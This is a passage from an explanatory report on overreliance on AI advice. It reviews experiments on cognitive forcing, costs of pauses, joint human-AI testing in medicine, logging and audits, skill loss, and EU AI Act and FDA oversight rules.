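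A rough estimate from the rounded averages may explain why the overall scores didn't improve. By this estimate, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. In 100 questions, a forcing step would produce about five more right answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. People became somewhat more selective, but right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so a small loss on it cancelled most of the gain.

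The three forcing steps did not differ reliably in their effects. None of them gave people information about ingredients the AI had not suggested removing. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* criticizes cognitive forcing in general because the explanation still covers only the AI's recommendation. When the AI was wrong, about a quarter of participants chose a different wrong ingredient, with or without a forcing step.

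Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them often, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Much of the support for this is a correlation between trusting or liking a system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. That could just mean that trusting people check less.

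The researchers also asked how much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised the share of best full replacements from 2% to 11% among the half who enjoyed hard thinking more. In the other half, the rise from 3% to about 6% could be due to chance. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, the two halves gained almost equally. Forcing steps may therefore mainly help people who already enjoy hard thinking, but this is not established. Only those people trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

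### More selective or just more suspicious

A forcing step that makes people reject advice, whether it is right or wrong, will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both in an experiment with 400 people. Everyone answered two hard law school admission questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer reminding people to verify it, some had coloured highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and some gave the reasoning but left people to work out which answer it supported.

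| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice | Refused wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% |

The rates cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Highlighting seems to have worked mostly by making people reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Withholding the answer did better, although people may still have missed some good advice. The disclaimer was the only version that improved both rates, and its combined score was reliably better than plain advice's. But this was the only reliable improvement in 12 comparisons of that score, so it may have been due to chance. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy.

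Participants also estimated how many beans were in a jar. When the AI left out the last step of its calculation, people ignored unhelpful advice more often (43% of the time instead of 15%), but they also moved towards helpful advice less often (67% instead of 91%). Bo and colleagues think many people decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. Everyone gave their own estimate before seeing the advice, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding a second forcing step.

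Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to choose meals for managing diabetes. Each person chose first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of support. Before any support, people who had been right at first kept their answer in 54% of the cases where the AI was wrong. People who had been wrong at first corrected their answer in 42% of the cases where the AI was right. People were not telling right advice from wrong, since they gave up right answers after wrong advice (46%) slightly more often than they corrected wrong answers after right advice (42%).

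One kind of support was a set of AI-written questions that prompted people to examine the AI's suggestion. Chen and colleagues say in one place that the questions made people more selective, and in another that they made reliance worse but improved accuracy. Yet when they tested accuracy, they found no significant change. So it is unclear whether the questions helped people tell right advice from wrong or only made them suspicious. One participant saw that the AI had mistakenly found pizza on a plate and wanted to pick the other plate because of the mistake.

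Showing the AI's confidence produced the most consistent improvement, though it hardly makes people pause. But only 18 people tried each kind of support, and they always got it on their third look at the question, so some may have improved just by thinking again. Others had stopped thinking by then, including one participant who had already decided before having to enter confidence ratings.

De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with people's need for cognition and the task's difficulty. This result doesn't show whether people also rejected more correct suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), apparently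 describing the same work, says that partial solutions did better than no explanation but worse than complete ones. That would make sense for the network task, because the complete path is also the easiest to check.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a psychiatry study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence, particularly among those with a low need for cognition. The meal experiments may therefore be a poor guide to professional judgement.

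There is less evidence for asking people to consider the opposite than some accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says the 2021 experiment showed that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three forcing steps in that experiment required people to do this.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built an interface that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion as they type. They first asked 47 people to write about a short story, and found that people who saw a complete AI answer reused more of its wording and tone. They then tried the interface with four students, who seemed to become more aware of what they were borrowing. The main experiment contained no wrong suggestions, so it could not test whether people resist bad advice.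 A writer could also respond to a high similarity score by rewording a false claim instead of removing it.

### Pausing only where errors are likely

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the small share of decisions they are likely to improve. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions with an AI, and in 50 of them people would accept wrong advice. A one-minute pause catches 40% of these errors. The office can flag 200 decisions that include 35 of those 50 errors.

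| | All 1,000 | The 200 flagged | The other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Errors caught by a pause | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Minutes spent | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Minutes per error caught | 50 | 14 | 133 |

Pausing only on the flagged decisions saves 800 minutes, but 15 errors then get no pause, and a pause would have caught six of them. Catching an error among the unflagged decisions therefore takes about 133 minutes of pausing, compared with an average of 50 across all decisions. Pausing on the unflagged decisions is worthwhile only if catching an error there is worth more than 133 minutes.

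Targeting also reduces the number of errors a pause causes by making people doubt good advice. Suppose a pause leads people to overturn 2% of the decisions that would otherwise have been right. Pausing on every decision would then catch 20 errors and cause 19, while pausing only on the flagged decisions would catch 14 and cause about three.

All of this depends on the flag picking out decisions that are more likely to be wrong. If the office chose 200 decisions at random, they would contain about ten errors, and each catch would again take 50 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition to predict where a pause will help. The AI's uncertainty is easier to obtain, but a flag based on it will miss the mistakes the AI makes confidently. If the process collects the person's first answer, disagreement between that answer and the AI's is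 another useful signal. Staff may also read the absence of a pause as approval, as clinicians might read Penda's green tick, so a designer should make clear that unflagged decisions can still be wrong.

### Habit, workarounds and the vendor

The 40% catch rate may not last. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly evaluated such steps within single sessions. Someone may read a prompt the first time but will probably dismiss it unread if it appears forty times a day. In the office example, if people got so used to a universal pause that its catch rate fell below 28%, it would catch fewer errors in total than a targeted pause that still caught 40%.

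Medical alerts, which hospitals have used for decades, suggest how people come to ignore warnings. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but a clinician who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. The main remedy for alert fatigue is to remove alerts that rarely change a decision.

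A step that people can't ignore can also cause harm. In a trial reported in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% of similar orders in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that delays and similar steps may be useless or harmful when time is short. They also doubt that steps designed for one person and one AI will transfer easily to a disaster response, where many people and systems depend on one another.

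People also find ways around a pause. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Someone who must answer first can type a random answer, and someone who dislikes one chatbot's questions can open another. Welzel and Vincent told their participants not to use outside language models but had to exclude seven of the 54 for using external tools. A hospital that adds a slow step to its approved AI may therefore lead some staff to use an unapproved one with no safeguards. Very fast or identical answers are a sign that people are skipping the thinking, although an expert may also answer quickly because the case is easy.

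The vendor also has reasons to remove the pause. Bo's participants rated plain advice as more helpful than any of the three altered versions. A company that chooses between designs by user ratings or completion time would probably choose the one without a pause. It would hear complaints about the pause immediately, but might never hear about an error the pause would have prevented, especially if the error harmed someone other than the user.

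Vendors have some commercial reason to keep a pause. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for people who build products, warns that overreliance can lead users to lose trust in a product and abandon it. It recommends friction and confirmation dialogues, among other measures, but adds that many measures can backfire. Vendors have the most reason to keep a pause when users notice the error and blame the product. Where users are unlikely to do either, a hospital or public office could require in its contract that the vendor ask before removing a pause.

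### Confirmation, trials and undo

Asking people to confirm an action a second time works well against slips, such as sending a message to the wrong person. It does little for someone who believes bad advice, because "Are you sure?" gives them nothing new to consider. A better confirmation states the consequence of the action and requires a fact the person has to look up. For example, before a pharmacist confirms a dose proposed by an AI, the software could ask for the patient's latest kidney result.

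Confirmation matters more when an AI agent carries out the step itself. Microsoft rates the risk of overreliance as higher when an AI can act without letting the user review what it does. An agent that books a flight could show the date, price and cancellation terms just before paying. If it also asked permission for every search, the user would soon approve the payment without reading the details.

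When a step is reversible, an undo period is often better than a confirmation because it doesn't interrupt people who were right. In 2007 the designer Aza Raskin argued that software should offer undo instead of warnings, since people learn to click through warnings without thinking. Some users in Sharma's conversations regretted messages Claude had drafted for them as soon as they sent them. A short delay before sending, with a cancel button, might have let them stop those messages. It would make more sense to hold the nurse's resignation letter overnight, because a bad mood can easily outlast a 30-second delay.

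An undo period works only if someone notices the error in time, and that person is often not the decision-maker. If a clerk follows an AI's wrong advice to stop a benefit, the claimant is the one most likely to know that the facts are wrong. The office could notify the claimant and keep paying for two weeks while she responds, which would achieve much more than giving the clerk two weeks to reconsider.

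Trials have a similar limit. A clinic can try an AI's new appointment schedule for a week and go back to the old one. But someone who tries a lower dose of seizure medicine may have a seizure during the trial, and may become too confused to judge how it is going. So the pause should come before the first reduction, and it has to include the neurologist.

A conversation has no obvious moment of commitment where a pause would go. *AI Watchdog* reports that, as far as its researchers know, nobody has tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in longer AI conversations. A sensible place to start would be when the user moves from discussing an action to planning it. For example, if a user who has been asking about side effects requests a schedule for stopping a medicine, the chatbot could ask whether the prescriber has agreed and withhold the schedule until they have.

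### Where to put a pause

The cost per catch from the office example can serve as a general rule. A pause is worth adding when:

loss that nobody can undo > cost of the pause ÷ (chance of an error × share of errors the pause catches)

The loss on the left depends on the stakes and on how easily the decision can be reversed. The downside of the pause includes the time it takes, any harm from the delay, and any good decisions it spoils.

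Suppose each error in the office wastes 600 minutes. If nobody can recover any of that time, the office should pause on all 1,000 decisions, because even on the unflagged ones the pauses take only 133 minutes per error caught. If an undo period recovers 90% of the time, each error wastes 60 minutes, and the office should pause only on the flagged decisions, where the pauses take 14 minutes per error caught. If each error wastes only ten minutes, the office should drop the pause.

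Under the rule, a step that could kill someone nearly always warrants a pause, except mainly in emergencies, when the delay could do as much harm as the error. A hospital can prepare for these by agreeing in advance, when there is more time to think, which recommendations staff should follow at once and which facts they must check first.

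## Testing the person and the AI together, before release and in use

A pause that helped volunteers choose meals may do nothing on a hospital ward, where staff are busier and know more. Designers therefore have to test the whole decision process with the people who will use it. This takes more work than testing the AI alone, because it requires participants, realistic cases and enough wrong advice from the AI to see how people respond to it.

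### A test before release

For the AI that advises a family doctor on moles, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write down what counts as an error, and how much harm each kind does, before anyone sees a result.
2. Collect past cases with known outcomes, including the blurred photographs and incomplete notes that doctors really get.
3. Run the AI alone on several thousand of them, which is cheap, and keep its mistakes.
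4. Build the test from ordinary cases, hard cases and a good number of those mistakes. Add a few cases that nobody could settle with the information given.
5. Assign doctors at random to judge the cases with or without the AI, under their usual time pressure, and score the AI alone on the same cases.
6. Report the results separately for right and wrong advice, then weight them by how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use.

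Real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too easy or too hard to spot. The doctors without the AI should have whatever they use now, such as a reference book or a search engine, since that is what the AI would replace.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends much the same for safety-critical AI. Representative users should show, in realistic conditions, that they can notice when the AI performs badly and take over in time to avoid an accident, even if inattentive or busy with something else. The society also wants working with these systems to be at least as safe as working without them, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not. Read literally, this would rule out an AI that prevents 50 deaths when it works and causes one when it fails. It makes sense to report the two situations separately,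 but the decision to release has to weigh them together.

Counting errors without weighting them by severity can reverse the result. Suppose the testers give a minor harm a weight of 1, a moderate one 10 and a severe one 100, and find the following in 1,000 cases.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 710 |
| AI alone | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 1,130 |
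| Doctor with the AI | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 960 |

With the AI, the doctor makes a quarter fewer errors but does about a third more weighted harm, because its advice sometimes leads her to send home a patient who has melanoma. If the weight for a severe harm were below about 17, she would do less weighted harm with the AI than without it. The weights are a value judgement, and testers who choose them after seeing the results can make either option look safer.

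### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the AI's advice is wrong in 2% of cases, or about four in a random sample of 200. If the doctor accepts the wrong advice in two of those four, her true acceptance rate for wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%, so the clinic learns almost nothing about overreliance from the test.

Rare harm is also hard to rule out. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

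(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of harm is 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 cases is about 5%. A tester who finds no harm in 300 cases therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 harmed patients a year in a network with 100,000 annual visits. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ n after n cases without harm. The tester would need 30,000 cases without harm to lower that limit to one in 10,000.

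Even a large trial can record too few serious events to show whether a tool is safe. In the randomised trial of AI Consult in Nairobi, Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients, of whom 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. After adjustment, this result is compatible with anything from 70% lower odds of such an event with the tool to 94% higher odds. The researchers call the tool safe in their abstract, but in the discussion they rightly accept that the trial is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe.

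Testers can get round part of the problem by including more wrong advice than people would normally meet. Suppose 50 doctors each judge 20 cases, and the AI is wrong in two of each doctor's 20. That gives 100 decisions on wrong advice, for which a random sample would need about 5,000 decisions. If the doctors get 40 of the 100 wrong, and doctors without the AI get 15 of the same cases wrong, the AI's mistakes add 25 wrong decisions per 100. The effect in ordinary use is then:

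2% × 25% = 0.5%, or five extra wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases

The tester would set these against the decisions that the AI's right advice corrects.

People who see a lot of wrong advice may become suspicious and check more than they would at work. Two wrong answers in 20 is a compromise, but it is still five times the real rate. This method also can't measure harm from mistakes the AI has not yet made, so the clinic has to keep checking for harm after release.

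### Nurses with good and bad predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) used this approach with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

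All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked without AI, with an AI estimate, as a percentage, of the risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both the estimate and the notes.

The three researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages measure the change in how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. For example, if they normally rated emergencies three points higher, a 100% drop would remove the gap, and a 120% drop would leave them slightly more worried about the patients who were fine.

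Some of these failures were on cases that participants handled easily without AI. Marking the relevant data made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even if the data didn't support it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else.

An average would have hidden much of this. If the AI improves performance by 60% when it is right and worsens it by 110% when it is wrong, performance is better on average with the AI as long as it is wrong less than about 35% of the time. Nurses on a ward could therefore do better on average with the AI and still miss patients in danger when it is wrong. For this reason, Morey and colleagues want testers to examine strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately.

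Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, so experienced nurses might be better at resisting bad predictions. The researchers did adjust for clinical experience, and they argue that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Ten cases also can't show how often the AI would be badly wrong on a real ward, and whether the ward would be better off with it depends on that rate.

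The three researchers also warn against simply fixing each fault a test finds, because every test misses some faults and a fix can create new ones. They would instead test whether people can recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. They concede that joint testing is slow and expensive. Most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, enough to detect a collapse as large as this one but far too few to measure rare harm.

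### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients at home have less training than nurses and nobody to hand over to. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten written scenarios in which someone has symptoms at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

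The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
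| Named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the best action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

After talking to a model, users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Users chose the best action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not reliably different from the control group's rate.

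The models could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time. They did so in about 69% of conversations, and users included one in their final lists in only about a third. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Users also struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In the users' final lists, 39% were relevant.

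Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly matched those of the real people. A company could still use simulated patients to find obvious faults early, but good results with them do not justify skipping the test with people.

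All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. Participants also acted out a scenario instead of describing their own symptoms, which might make them either less thorough or calmer than real patients. The models alone chose the best action only 56% of the time on average, which limited how much users could gain from their advice on that question. But the health workers in Kano had the same difficulty with real patients, since the AI received only what they had written down.

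### Unsafe steps on the way to a right diagnosis

The nurses and the members of the public judged each case once, but a hospital patient's care involves many decisions, and the final diagnosis can be right even if some earlier decisions were dangerous. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database, and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public collection.

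They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, they gave the AI only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, and asked it to recommend tests, treatments and next steps. Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of the cases for potential harm, from none to severe, and senior doctors settled the large disagreements. The raters knew the patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available when the AI made it.

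In the Chinese hospital's cases, 55.2% of the sequences that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital's cases, 35.2% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision.

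These percentages depend partly on how many decisions a hospital stay contains. If every stay had four decisions, each with an independent 20% chance of being potentially harmful, 59% of stays would contain at least one potentially harmful decision. The rate per decision, which is easier to compare with other tests, was 23% at admission and 29% at the last stage before discharge, when there would be little time left to catch a mistake.

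The researchers then took 150 first errors and tested what happened when someone corrected the AI. They either told the AI only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, or explained the problem, the right action and the reason.

| After the correction | Bare rejection | Detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The AI fixed it and its next decision was defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
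| A new, unrelated risk appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

For every 100 errors, a detailed correction fixed about 49 more than a bare rejection, but was followed by about ten more new risks. Detailed correction still looks better overall, unless the new risks are much worse than the original errors. A "reject" button with no room for a reason is therefore a poor way to correct an AI. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI sometimes kept using a correction after new test results had made it out of date, so a doctor who corrects an AI also needs to check its later recommendations.

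The audit's raters judged the potential harm from the advice. No clinician acted on it and no patient received the care, so nobody knows how many of the dangerous recommendations a doctor would have stopped. The researchers made the corrections, and they had more time than a doctor would have on a ward round. The headline rates cover only AI systems, so they don't show whether doctors would have done better.

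The results also depend heavily on how raters understand harm. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). An AI judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical raters. A hospital that wants to save money by letting an AI score the test should first compare the AI's harm ratings with those of its own doctors.

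### Harmful advice that reached the record

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what clinicians did with advice from Penda's first, push-button version of AI Consult in real visits between July and September 2024. Thirty doctors reviewed the records of 1,469 visits.

The researchers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%. In 67 of these, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 visits, the AI helped clinicians remove or reduce a risk in their first notes. So the tool reduced more risks than it added, but clinicians took up 58% of the potentially harmful advice and, by the researchers' count, only 22% of the beneficial advice.

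When the researchers rechecked the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns, they found that in most of them the AI had endorsed, or failed to object to, a mistake the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopted" that advice simply by carrying on, but had to change her plan to adopt beneficial advice. This difference could explain the result even if clinicians were no more inclined to trust bad advice than good. Most of these cases are missed chances to prevent harm, rather than harm that wouldn't have happened without the AI. The recheck also found that many of the major concerns were matters of judgement, and one reviewer had supplied ten of the 37.

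Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. With no injuries in 67 cases, the rule of three suggests the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have opened the tool more often for difficult patients, so the figures can't show whether patients were safer with the tool than without it.

### What to record in use

The reviewers could do this work only because the records held the clinician's first notes, the AI's advice and the final notes. Many systems keep only the final decision, or a count of how often users accept the advice. A useful record of each decision would contain:

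- what the AI received, what it answered, and which version of the model and system prompt produced the answer
- the person's first answer, if the process asks for one, and the final decision
- whether the person opened the evidence, how long they took, and why they overruled the AI if they did
- what happened to the affected person, as far as anyone can find out
- cases in which the AI gave no advice or nobody consulted it

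The last item is meant to catch omission errors and falling use. The records will contain private information, so the organisation should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

Someone then has to review a sample of the decisions. The sample should include decisions chosen at random, because reviewing only complaints and overrides would miss cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. It also has to be large enough to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose an office audits 100 decisions a month, normally finds two errors, and investigates if it finds five or more. If the error rate doubles to 4%, each monthly audit has about a 60% chance of missing the change. Pooling several months of audits would detect it more reliably, but later.

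Another method comes from airport security, where screening machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then display a message that it was a test. An organisation could similarly plant wrong AI advice to learn how often staff catch it. The software would have to identify the advice as wrong before anyone acted on it, and in urgent care even that delay might be too dangerous. For doctors, it is probably safer to plant wrong advice in old cases during training.

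Updates are a reason to test again, because even a model that makes fewer mistakes may make new ones that staff have not learned to recognise. HFES recommends new training whenever the developer updates the software. This seems unrealistic for a chatbot that changes every few weeks, but an organisation could rerun a short test with a few dozen known mistakes and retrain staff if the results change.

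### Whether people lose their skills

An organisation can also become less safe over time if people who use an AI every day get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths with the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

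Critics pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned doctors to use the AI, so something else could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of procedures almost doubled after clinics introduced the AI, from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose so much skill. Even with the AI on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures. Their skill may have fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the busier clinics may have been finding fewer adenomas with or without it.

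The result is a good reason to measure skill loss but weak evidence of its size. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then have them all work without it.

In theory, helpful advice can also leave people less skilled than they might be. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor sees. In their example, the doctor misreads the most informative of three tests. Her error score on the first patient is 0.0925 if the algorithm hides that test and 0.2525 if it shows all three. But if she learns what a test means by using it once, her error with all three tests falls to zero from the second patient on, while without the most informative test it stays at 0.09. By the third patient, showing her all three has produced less total error. Real doctors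 learn more slowly, so the early mistakes do more harm, and the patients who suffer them are not the ones who benefit later.

How much skill loss matters depends on the person's role. Few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division, but a doctor who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, or take over when it fails, needs the skill that using the AI every day may wear away. A hospital could have her judge 20 old cases without the AI every few months and compare the results with her earlier ones. Twenty cases per doctor would reveal only a large decline, so the hospital would have to pool results across a department to detect a smaller one.

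### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that employers use to select applicants and that public bodies use to assess benefit claims. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

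These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and the later one for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Article 14 would usually not cover a general chatbot when someone asks it about their medicine, because the chatbot's maker does not offer it for a high-risk purpose.

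The United States has no equivalent general duty. For medical software, the main question is whether it counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines
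- it gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software

An AI that reads photographs of moles fails the first condition, so the exemption doesn't cover it. In its 2022 guidance interpreting the conditions, the FDA treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

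This relaxation is understandable, because nobody benefits when software has to list bad options to avoid regulation. But the developer decides in advance that only one option is appropriate, and the AI may be wrong about the particular patient. The pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover also had a recommendation that looked obviously right.

### Whether required oversight works

Both sets of rules mainly require that a person be able to oversee the AI. But people who can review the reasons for a recommendation may not do so, and many in Kim's experiment never opened a link. People who know about automation bias may still fail to resist it. And the power to reject an AI's output, which Article 14 requires, may achieve little if the AI carries on with the case, since a bare rejection fixed only a quarter of the errors in Chen and colleagues' audit.

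Staff may not always follow oversight procedures. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* covers 87 nurses in Romania who used an AI to spot patients at risk. About half (50.6%) used it as the hospital's procedure required. The figure was 70.3% among nurses trained in the rules for AI and 36.0% among the others. The training may have helped, but the trained nurses also felt better supported by their hospitals and were more confident with digital tools. The study included only a minority of the 311 nurses on those wards. Compliance also doesn't measure safety, because a nurse can follow every step of a procedure and still accept a wrong prediction.

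In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

That proposal would fit the European rules without much rewriting. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures they set in advance. Regulators could ask that these measures include the share of the AI's known mistakes that typical overseers catch and the share of its right answers that they overturn. A small company might find such a test expensive, but having 50 people judge 20 cases each would cost little compared with building and certifying a medical product. If the overseers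 catch almost none of the mistakes, the organisation would have to redesign their job or stop counting them as a safeguard.
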